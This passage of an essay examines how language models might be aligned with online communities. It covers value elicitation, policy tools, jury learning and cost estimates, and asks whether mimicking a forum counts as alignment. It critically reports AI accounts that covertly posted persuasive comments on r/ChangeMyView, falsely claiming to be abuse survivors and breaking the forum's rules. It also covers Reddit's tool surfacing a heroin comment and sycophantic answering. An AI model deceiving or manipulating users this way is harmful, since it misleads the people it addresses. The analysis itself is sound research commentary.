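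1. The participant chose one of three questions for a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and one from somebody asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.
2. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what a chatbot should consider when replying. If the participant offered a slogan, GPT-4 could ask what good thing lay behind it, when they had lived by that value themselves, or whom they admired for living by it.
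3. GPT-4 put the answer on a "values card" with a title and a list of things to attend to, and the participant could edit it. 97% of participants got this far.
4. The participant read cards from other people and picked those that seemed wise for the chosen question.
5. The participant read three stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser.

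When a majority thought a move had made the person wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one and labelled it with the kind of situation it applied to. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm best known from Google's search engine. A value scores well if arrows lead to it from other values that score well. On the running forum, members might judge "finish what you start" wiser than "earn respect", and "be able to run next year" wiser than "finish what you start". "Be able to run next year" then gains from both judgments, even if nobody compared it directly with "earn respect". This assumes that judgments carry over from one comparison to the next, which the study had tested only over short chains of comparisons.

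Most participants (89%) thought their value had ended up in a fair place in the graph, and 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. When Klingefjord and colleagues reran the Polis exercise with similar samples, the Polis participants gave less favourable answers about the process. People can like a process that reaches poor conclusions, though, so these answers don't show that the conclusions were good.

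The researchers also hoped the ranking would identify expertise without anyone deciding in advance who the experts were. They identified 60 conversations with people who had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it concerns a single value that came up in only 22% of those conversations.

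The method achieves agreement partly by excluding some of what participants say. "Abortion is murder" doesn't count as a value under its definition, so the interviewer looks for something more personal behind the slogan. That can reveal common ground, but it can also discard a conviction the participant would keep however long they reflected. It is somewhat reassuring that people who began with slogans felt as well represented as everyone else.

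A bigger worry is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could test for this by telling some participants the same story in reverse.

Even so, this method involves more reflection than a vote on principles. Participants had to explain their first answer and then consider a reason for moving beyond a value. But they judged a fictional person's change of mind, not their own, and nobody asked them again a month later.

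The 2024 study stopped before training a model. Much of its team, now part of a larger group, returned to the subject in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that neither preferences nor free text can represent values properly. If someone puts career before family, a preference ranking can't show whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. A written principle such as "be helpful to users" doesn't settle whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which would also record why a value matters, how it relates to other values, and what would count as an improvement on it.

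They describe this approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They also warn that after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to separate what a user wanted from what the system suggested and the user accepted, a warning that also applies to GPT-4's interviews.

### Arguing over cases

PolicyCraft, a website for writing policies together, is designed to expose conflicts like the one on r/ChangeMyView, where members supported a rule but rejected its results. Users attach concrete cases to each policy and vote on whether each case should be allowed, regardless of the current policy. If the votes conflict with the policy, users can argue about the case or rewrite the policy. This process is close to a group version of Rawls's narrow reflective equilibrium.

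Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested their system, PolicyCraft, with 68 students in two university classes, who wrote rules for using generative AI in their coursework. The researchers randomly gave some students in each class a version without the features for cases.

| | Policies proposed | Policies with majority support |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1, with cases | 19 | 14 (74%) |
| Class 1, without cases | 31 | 7 (23%) |
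| Class 2, with cases | 11 | 8 (73%) |
| Class 2, without cases | 19 | 7 (37%) |

Students who worked with cases also found it easier to understand why others disagreed. The percentages make the tool look slightly better than it was, because in the second class it produced only one more well-supported policy than the simpler version did. It mainly helped students write fewer policies that nobody wanted. Instructors revised the popular policies and adopted them for the rest of the term. But taking part counted towards the students' grades, an incentive that a forum's members would not have.

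These rules applied to students, but a developer could turn similar rules into a model's constitution and use the cases to test whether the model applies it as members intended.

Wikipedia's editors have used cases in work more directly related to AI. Wikipedia uses classifiers to flag damaging edits. With Wikibench, editors choose edits, label them as damaging or not, discuss their disagreements and settle on a shared label. The tool also keeps the individual labels, so a developer can see whether editors broadly agreed or were closely divided.

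In the week-long *Wikibench* study (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024), 12 editors labelled 757 edits. Five other editors then discussed, from scratch, 33 edits whose new labels differed from those of an older system in which each editor had worked alone. Their conclusions matched the Wikibench labels more often than the older ones. The numbers are small, but the editors were members of a real online community applying its own standards, and they also refined the label definitions as they worked.

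### Deciding whose answers count

A community that answers questions about a model also needs a way to decide who gets a say. *PolicyKit* (2020) presents software that lets communities write their governance procedures as short programs that run on their own platform. For example, a forum could require a random panel of members to approve any change to a model's constitution. Members can use the same software to propose changes to these procedures.

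*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that lets the developer choose whose judgments count. A model is trained on a dataset that many people have labelled, and learns to predict how each of them would judge a new example. The developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, which for the running forum might be nine lurkers, two regulars and one former member. The program repeatedly draws juries that fit this description, averages the predicted verdicts within each jury, and takes the median of those averages.

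Simulating a jury makes the developer's choice of judges explicit, but someone first has to persuade enough lurkers to label examples. The simulated jurors don't deliberate, so the result predicts how people would each react on their own.

| Method | How it combines answers | How the result reaches a model | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Agreement across opinion groups | Training on the principles | A national sample, in an experiment |
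| Community models | Agreement across opinion groups | The model revises each draft to fit the principles | Three real communities, which then made little use of their models |
| Moral graph elicitation | Votes on which value is wiser, ranked by PageRank | Proposed, but not carried out in the 2024 study | A national sample, in an experiment |
| PolicyCraft | Votes on cases and policies | No direct link | Two classes, which adopted revised policies |
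| Wikibench | Discussion that ends in a shared label | The labels test existing classifiers | Twelve Wikipedia editors, in a field study |
| Jury learning | Median verdict of simulated juries | The model predicts the verdicts | Researchers, in a demonstration on labelled data |
| PolicyKit | Whatever procedure the community writes | No direct link | Its designers, in example procedures |

### Choices from five countries

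Meta's Community Alignment dataset has a different purpose, though it sounds the most relevant. To build it, Zhang and colleagues hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling company. Each person repeatedly chose the best of four replies from a language model, usually over several turns of conversation. They explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. At least ten people judged replies to each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can see where opinions differ.

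The project began because language models' replies reflected too few of the values people wanted, a problem that would affect any forum too. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same countries and found wide differences in the values they wanted replies to express. The English replies of 21 language models matched only 41% of these preferences. When four candidate replies were generated in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. This rose to 60% when the researchers told a model to write four replies reflecting diverse values.

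Members can only choose among the replies they are shown. If all four replies to the runner with a sore shin recommend seeing a doctor, members' choices will show which wording they like, but not whether they would have preferred a training plan.

The dataset is therefore a good source on how people's preferences differ, but it doesn't contain one community's endorsed values. The annotators share a country at most, and have no common forum, rules or history. They chose what they liked at the time, without learning more about the subject, returning to the question later or trying to agree on an answer. Zhang and colleagues call learning diverse preferences an intermediate step.

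### What asking costs

Asking members what they endorse is slow and expensive, can hurt vulnerable people, and may favour those who express themselves well. Density-guided response optimization avoids these problems by using only posts that a community has already accepted. In 2026, Lin and Wei built their benchmark for 6,919 communities without asking members anything. A language model wrote the profile of each subreddit's shared values from its 50 most upvoted posts, and other language models judged the replies.

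Asking 500 members what they endorse, for 15 minutes each, would take 125 hours. Paying them the $28 to $90 an hour that Meta's annotators earned would cost between $3,500 and $11,250. The interviews for the moral graph used about 35,000 tokens per person, so 500 interviews would use about 17.5 million. At $10 per million tokens, that would add about $175.

A company that deploys a model on a large forum can afford to ask 500 active members what they endorse, but volunteer moderators may not be able to. Doing this for every community in Lin and Wei's benchmark would cost at least $24 million, and many small forums don't have 500 active members.

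Smaller studies can still be useful. The 12 Wikipedia editors were offered $150 each, or $1,800 in total, and some declined the money because they saw the work as part of their volunteering. A developer can also save effort by asking members only about questions on which posts, votes and rules conflict.

The risk of harm depends on the questions. An interviewer that asks for personal stories, as GPT-4 sometimes did, could distress someone on an eating disorder forum. It would be safer to show members replies to an invented person, let them skip anything, and have a clinician review the material first. Some risk would remain, and in some communities a developer may have to rely on former members who are well enough to help.

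Failing to ask members can also harm them. The former prisoners knew that therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what clients tell them, so the standard advice to confide in a therapist could put them in danger. Members probably wouldn't discuss this where a parole officer might read it, so an archive of their posts could easily miss it. The Collective Intelligence Project thinks a panel of outside experts would probably have missed it too. A group like this should also control who can read its constitution, because it lists what its members fear.

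The methods vary in how much they favor articulate members. Voting on Polis requires no writing, while PolicyCraft requires users to write and defend proposals. An interviewer can help people put their views into words, but might also supply the opinion. Even so, any of these methods gives a lurker who answers more influence than training on posts would.

### The comparison nobody has reported

None of these studies compares a chatbot built on members' considered answers with one trained on the same members' posts. The closest evidence comes from two Wikipedia classifiers. ORES was trained on editors' explicit judgments about whether edits were damaging, while Revert-Risk, its intended replacement, was trained on whether other editors had undone an edit.

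Revert-Risk's developers had found that it did better than ORES at predicting which edits would be undone. When Kuo and colleagues tested both models against the Wikibench labels, ORES did better, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.79 for Revert-Risk. In one case, an editor had removed vandalism and the vandal kept undoing the repair. Revert-Risk flagged the repair as damaging, apparently because it resembled edits that people undo.

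So each classifier did better on the kind of evidence it was trained on. The comparison is suggestive, but the classifiers probably differ in other ways too, and neither writes replies.

Goyal and colleagues gave GPT-4o a psychological theory of basic human values and asked it to judge which comments suited each subreddit. It reached an AUROC of 0.60, well below the classifiers trained on votes. But votes also determined which answers counted as correct, and the values came from a general theory, not from members. The result therefore can't show whether a model built on values that members endorse would serve them worse.

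A fair test needs judges whose answers trained none of the models. A research team could run one on a forum like the runners', with the agreement of its moderators:

1. Recruit regulars, lurkers and former members, and randomly divide them into builders and judges.
2. Have the builders discuss real cases, with a physiotherapist available to answer factual questions, until they settle on a set of principles and example replies.
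3. Make four versions of the same language model. Train one on the forum's posts, one on its upvoted replies and one on the builders' work. Leave the fourth unchanged and simply tell it the forum's name.
4. Give all four the same new questions from newcomers, and select mainly those on which their advice differs.
5. Show the judges pairs of replies without revealing which model wrote them. Ask which one sounds more like the forum, and which one they would want a newcomer to receive.
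6. Give the judges the relevant facts and the best arguments for each reply, wait a week, and ask the second question again.

The unchanged model is a useful comparison because language models have already learned a lot about many forums, so both kinds of training may add little. The team should also show half of the judges replies that have all been rewritten in the same plain style. Otherwise, judges could rate a model's advice higher because its jokes were better. The judges should see the replies privately, so that no newcomer follows experimental advice about a real injury.

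If judges prefer one model 60% of the time, the team would need about 200 independent judgments to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a 55% preference, it would need about 780. Answers from the same person aren't fully independent, so the team should recruit more judges instead of asking a few people hundreds of questions.

If the model trained on posts won on voice but lost on advice after the week's wait, then imitating this forum's posts would differ from serving what its members endorse. If the model trained on upvotes did as well as the builders' model after that wait, the forum could reasonably decide not to pay for the builders' model. The judges might also change their minds only because one side's arguments came last, so the team would have to vary the order.

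## Does a model that mimics a platform count as aligned with its community?

Researchers and companies have already exposed forum members to AI systems built on their writing. The moderators of the subreddits r/ChangeMyView and r/FamilyMedicine rejected the result.

### A "Community Aligned" model on r/ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran accounts on r/ChangeMyView that posted comments written by language models. They randomly assigned each new post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies were based only on the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their posting history. "Community Aligned" replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned a delta. For every post, the models wrote 16 candidate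 replies and an AI judge picked one in a knockout tournament.

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts. They analysed 478, after leaving out posts that later disappeared.

| Comments | Who wrote them | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 | 17% | 12% to 23% |
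| Community Aligned | Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human baseline | Members | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The model fitted to the forum earned deltas about three times as often as people did, but only about half as often as models with no such training. The fine-tuning may not explain this lower rate, because the other conditions also drew on Claude and Llama. To isolate its effect, the researchers would have needed a condition that used only an unchanged GPT-4o. The human baseline isn't directly comparable either, since members posted whatever they wrote, while the judge picked each machine-written comment from 16 candidates. The researchers later decided not to publish, so these figures come from an extended abstract.

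*Can AI Change Your View?* uses "Community Aligned" to mean fitting the forum's writing style and implicit norms. Members seemed to accept the comments. The accounts in all three conditions together collected more than 10,000 karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, and the researchers say no member suggested that AI might have written the comments.

But the forum also had explicit rules that banned bots and required people to disclose AI-written comments, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that the researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules. When the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, they called the forum "a decidedly human space that rejects undisclosed AI as a core value", in a statement that Administrata's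 *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reproduces.

The fine-tuned model could hardly have learned this value from its training data, because comments show little about who members think should be allowed to write them. People presumably wrote nearly all the delta-winning comments, so the data held no examples of a comment that members rejected because a machine had written it.

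The moderators were stating a value on members' behalf, and members might disagree with them. It would be useful to ask the people who awarded the deltas. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that one account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and another claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Someone persuaded by the shelter worker's experience might well withdraw the delta on learning that the worker didn't exist. The abstract includes no follow-up with the people who awarded deltas.

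The moderators were open to some research on AI persuasion. They told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand, and pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. So "Community Aligned" may have fairly described how the comments read, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the community wanted the model there.

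### Reddit Answers and the heroin comment

Reddit's AI search tool, Reddit Answers, finds posts and comments relevant to a question and summarizes them with quotations. Like a model that mimics the platform, it treats what people have posted as the material for a good answer, but it isn't strictly such a model because it doesn't pose as a member.

In October 2025, a user reading r/FamilyMedicine in Reddit's app noticed "Related Answers" attached to a thread. 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* reports that one of them, about managing pain without opioids, suggested kratom, a herbal extract that US regulators warn people not to take. The AI tool also surfaced a comment that KnowTechie quotes as "Heroin, ironically, has saved my life in those instances." According to dev.ua, the commenter had also described becoming addicted.

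The moderators of r/FamilyMedicine couldn't switch off Reddit Answers. Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025) reports that they put a notice at the top of the forum saying they "do NOT and CANNOT endorse Reddit Answers" and urging members to disregard it. A healthcare worker who had tested the tool warned that readers could easily mistake its answers for advice the forum endorsed.

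Reddit then stopped showing Related Answers on sensitive topics beneath posts, but Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* found no sign that Reddit planned to give moderators control over the tool. Reddit has since expanded its AI answers. In September 2026 it announced a test of an "Ask" tab in search results and widened a test of AI summaries of what users write about products, according to Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026). Neither that month's changelog nor October's includes an opt-out for moderators. The product summaries cover health and beauty, so sellers who plant posts, as 404 Media found peptide companies doing, might now reach shoppers through Reddit's own tool.

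*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) audited the tool with 10,000 questions based on posts from 20 advice and support subreddits, including r/AskDocs and r/mentalhealth, and submitted each question three times. The tool refused only about 1% of them, so Reddit's change seems to have affected where answers appear more than which questions the tool will answer.

A typical answer combined posts from about seven communities. Only 16% to 18% of the posts came from the subreddit where the question was asked. An answer that appears under a post on r/FamilyMedicine may therefore draw very little from that community.

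Within each thread, the tool favoured comments that were already popular. The median comment it used had outscored 91% of its thread, compared with 45% for the median comment it left out. It almost never used comments that moderators had marked as official. The odds of it selecting one were about a hundredth of the odds for an otherwise similar comment, so a moderator's warning would probably not reach the summary.

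### Reasons to accept the label

The moderators' objections leave open whether imitation can ever count as alignment. One argument that it can is that a community's norms partly consist of what its members do. An archived Reddit content policy describes each community's culture as shaped explicitly by the rules that moderators enforce, and implicitly by members' votes. Suppose runners on the invented forum mark a finished race by posting a picture of their muddy shoes. Nobody decided on this custom, but a newcomer who posts such a picture is following it correctly. Members can't all be mistaken about the custom, because it consists only of what they do. A model that imitates the community well is also following its norms on matters like this.

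Members' posts can establish a community's customs, but not the truth of its beliefs about the world. If every runner posted that a stress fracture heals faster under load, the claim would still be false. Members also correct each other. A regular may tell someone who boasts about running injured to stop encouraging newcomers to do the same, and a moderator may delete the boast. A model trained to produce one reply at a time from the posts that survive will learn much more about how members boast than about how they stop each other.

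Imitation may also protect a community from outsiders who misjudge it. On forums for people who use drugs, members share advice about safer use and overdoses, which an automated filter could mistake for promoting drugs. Recovery Research Institute's *Could Online Reddit Discussion Groups for Individuals with Opioid Problems be Therapeutic?* describes a study of one such forum, where members' comments were almost always supportive and very rarely undermined recovery. The study covered a single day and could not show whether the comments helped anyone. Still, a developer who judged the forum by its subject might have filtered out that support.

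This is a good reason not to guess what members would endorse, but a much weaker reason not to ask them. Imitation also still gives outsiders a say, because a developer chooses which posts to use and where to deploy the model. In both Reddit cases, the outsiders using members' posts overrode the community's moderators.

Developers can't always ask members what they endorse. A list of respondents could endanger people who document a war, for example. For such groups, an archive of posts may be the best evidence a developer can get, but it is still evidence about posts. Calling the resulting model "aligned" hides how little the developer knows about what members endorse. The developer also has more reason than usual to be open about this uncertainty, because a mistake could do unusual damage in these groups.

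The most technical argument comes from research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI reflect the variety of people's values instead of an average. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three forms of it:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question.
- A steerably pluralistic model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when someone asks it to.
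- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

If G(y | x) is the share of the population that would give answer y to question x, and p(y | x) is the model's probability of giving it, the distributional form requires

p(y | x) = G(y | x)

for every answer. Ordinary imitation aims at something very similar, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest training on more text from the population as one way to get there. The category is still in use, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists the same three forms.

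Matching the spread of opinion matters because many populations have no single view. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) examined pairs of a survey question and a country in GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international opinion data. In 56.8% of the pairs, no answer had more than 60% support. A model that always gave the most popular answer would misrepresent many people.

Training on approval can produce that kind of model. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, classifies a method that filters out substantial disagreement within groups as steering rather than distribution matching. By the same reasoning, a model trained with DPO on upvoted replies wouldn't count as distributionally pluralistic.

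Imitation also matches posts rather than the people the definition concerns, so a model that perfectly imitated the running forum's archive would misrepresent what most of the forum's members think.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model matching the distribution of members' views would often repeat common opinions, even harmful ones, though limiting which answers count as reasonable might help. They consider this kind of matching, called distributional pluralism, crucial for simulating a population or piloting a survey, but unsuitable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) likewise finds it especially important when models stand in for people in social science research. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that inequality shapes these distributions, so copying them can reproduce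 existing exclusions while appearing neutral.

This research therefore supports calling a model aligned with a community, in the sense of representing it accurately, if the model matches the members and not just their posts. It gives much less support to using that model to advise them.

### Harm and permission

A model can be faithful to a community whether or not it causes harm. GPT-4chan and the models of eating disorder communities did well by their developers' standards partly because they reproduced harmful posts. Someone who defends calling such models "aligned" could reply that the word describes a model's relationship to a community and doesn't imply that the model is good, just as a henchman can loyally serve a gangster's aims. On this view, a model that helps a board harass strangers may be aligned with the board, and the harm shows only that alignment with a community isn't enough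 to make a model acceptable.

The reply works for harm to outsiders but not for harm to members. Suppose a runner gets advice from a model to train on a fracture, but would have wanted different advice if they had known the facts. The model has then failed by the standards of someone it was supposed to be aligned with. Whether to call the model aligned depends mainly on whether the members themselves would object.

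Members also never agreed to have their posts used as the standard for a model's behavior. Someone who joked about shins in 2019 was talking to other runners. Retraction Watch notes that OpenAI has an agreement with Reddit to train on its content, but that agreement doesn't show that a forum's members approve of what a developer builds. For example, r/FamilyMedicine's moderators disowned a tool made by Reddit itself.

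A developer who describes a model as aligned with a community is claiming that it meets that community's standard. Members are entitled to dispute that claim, even though hardly any AI model has its users' permission for the values it follows.

The answer could change if members gave permission. If the runners knew what was in their archive and voted for a clearly labelled bot that teased people in the forum's style, a good imitation would be what they endorsed. The objection is to a developer adopting imitation as the standard without asking, and a community that likes the results can remove that objection by agreeing to the standard.

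### A post among peers and an answer from an assistant

Even when members are happy to read a post from each other, they may not want an assistant to give the same reply. The person who wrote that heroin had saved their life was describing their own experience, which included addiction. Anyone reading the comment in its thread can see that it is one person's story, read the replies and look at the commenter's other posts. Someone who asks an assistant about pain may rely on its answer alone and take a story in it as a suggestion.

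Goyal and colleagues measured part of this change. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the comments that Reddit Answers quoted, but only 0.06% of the answers it built from them. The tool was also less likely to select comments about personal experience and more likely to select formal ones. The researchers call the result "evidentiary flattening", because one person's experience can be written in the same voice as a claim that many comments support. GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini also used far fewer first-person words than the comments did, so the problem isn't limited to Reddit's tool. The audit did not test whether readers trusted the answers more or made different decisions.

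A mimicking model has the opposite problem, because it writes in the first person about experiences it never had. A runner might boast, "Ran my first marathon on a shin like that", but the same sentence is false when a model writes it. Labelling posts as AI-written doesn't fully solve this. The software developer Simon Willison compares the Zurich bots with Meta's AI accounts on Facebook, one of which claimed to have a child in a New York programme for gifted pupils. Meta had clearly labelled the posts, but the child didn't exist, and a parent could learn nothing from the supposed experience.

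The number of replies matters as well. Suppose 5% of replies on the running forum advise an injured newcomer to rest. If replies are independent, the chance that a thread of 20 contains at least one such warning is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A newcomer who gets one reply from a model that copies the forum's proportions exactly has a 5% chance of seeing the warning. That makes the newcomer about 13 times less likely to read the advice that matters.

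What a user says to an assistant also influences its answer. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) distinguishes the spread of a model's answers across all users from the answers one user gets after expressing a view. Suppose 95% of injured newcomers make clear that they hope to keep running, and 5% that they hope to stop. A model that told everyone what they hoped to hear would match the forum's 95-to-5 split exactly, but it would never give anyone a reason to reconsider, whereas strangers in a forum thread often do.

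What members endorse depends partly on who is speaking and what the listener needs, so they can enjoy a boast from a regular and object to the same words from an assistant without contradicting themselves. Even if an archive contained only posts that members endorsed as posts, a developer would still have to find out what members wanted from a model.

### Imitation as evidence or as style

Developers can make more modest use of a model that imitates a community, whether or not it counts as aligned. They can treat it as evidence about the community's members, or use it to adjust how another model writes, without making resemblance the goal.

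Modular Pluralism, a method from 2024, uses imitation as evidence. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a general model that draws on several models of particular communities, with a further model merging their answers into a summary of different perspectives. For the injured newcomer, a model of the running forum might supply reasons to keep training and a model of a physiotherapists' forum might supply reasons to stop, but neither would decide the answer alone.

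The quality of the summary depends on the models behind it. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) points out that the method assumes each community model represents its population well, which is a strong assumption and hard to test. A developer can partly check this assumption by asking a sample of members some of the same questions, where that is safe.

A model may also give the community's usual answers for the wrong reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) studied how closely models followed the decision policies of different organisations. In one domain, models reached similar accuracy in their final answers even though they differed greatly in how well they followed the intended process. A model that has copied a forum's answers to familiar questions could likewise depart from members' values on a new kind of question, which is a reason to treat its predictions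 as provisional, however well it has done so far.

A developer could use imitation for style by having one model work out advice from principles that members endorse and a second model, trained on the forum's posts, rewrite it in the forum's voice. The newcomer might read, "Rest it, get it looked at, and let the rest of us be idiots on your behalf." A final check would compare the two versions and reject the rewrite if it changed the advice or described an injury the model never had.

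A forum's style can change the content of an answer. Its usual confidence can turn "probably a strain" into "just a strain", and its sarcasm can leave a newcomer unsure whether to rest. On a support forum, where members mostly help by describing their own lives, a model can't honestly do the same in the first person, so it has to give up much of the style. It could instead say that several members have described the same thing and link to their posts. Goyal and colleagues recommend something similar for search tools, which would attribute personal accounts to the people who gave them and show whether a recommendation reflects broad agreement or a few people's views.

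### When the two targets nearly coincide

On some forums, a good imitation might give members most of what they would endorse. r/AskHistorians is a promising candidate. People ask questions about the past, members try to give answers of academic quality, and moderators strictly enforce unusual rules to maintain that standard. Its posts already do much the same job as an assistant's answers, because someone knowledgeable explains something to a person who relies on the explanation.

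Strict moderation can also bring the archive closer to what members endorse. Suppose people submit 100 replies to a forum, and members would endorse 40 of them on reflection.

| What moderators remove | Endorsed replies left | Other replies left | Share of surviving replies that members endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of the 60 other replies | 40 | 54 | 43% |
| 57 of the 60 other replies and 2 of the 40 endorsed ones | 38 | 3 | 93% |
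| Half of each kind | 20 | 30 | 40% |

A model that imitated the surviving replies would give an endorsed answer 93% of the time in the second row but only 40% in the third, even though moderators removed half of the replies in both. Strict moderation helps only if it removes what members would reject after reflection. The survey of r/ChangeMyView found that members often disagreed with moderators about particular comments.

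Gerard and Volkova's density method performed strongly on r/AskHistorians. This fits the idea that typical replies resemble preferred ones on a strictly moderated forum, though the test measured votes rather than considered judgments.

Even there, imitation could cause failures that are hard to notice because the model's answers look like members' posts. A question may go unanswered if no qualified person sees it, which is better than a bad answer, but a model trained only on questions with replies gets no examples of leaving a question unanswered. It could also learn what a well-sourced answer looks like and attach references that don't support its claims. Such an answer might get full marks on a test of style, but members who value accuracy would reject it once they checked it.

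GPT-4chan imitates posts from /pol/, an anonymous, barely moderated board that lacks most of what makes r/AskHistorians promising. Nobody knows what /pol/'s posters would endorse on reflection, so the model doesn't prove that imitating a community differs from serving it. If most posters would stand by the abuse, GPT-4chan came close to doing both, and the main problem is what it does to other people. But imitating the posters is far from serving them if most are joking or showing off. The model's output is the same in both cases, so it can't show which is true.

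The /pol/ board shows that a faithful imitation of a community can be harmful, so resemblance doesn't guarantee good behaviour. But people chose /pol/ as an example because it is so extreme, and it provides little evidence about forums for runners, gardeners or historians.

r/ChangeMyView and r/FamilyMedicine are better evidence of a gap between a community's text and its values. Both have moderators who care how the forum works, and the conflicts didn't depend on members being malicious. But they are only two cases, and the evidence about them comes mostly from moderators. Reporters also covered them because something had gone wrong. If a forum somewhere has a clearly labelled bot that writes in the house style and pleases nearly everyone, it probably hasn't made the news.
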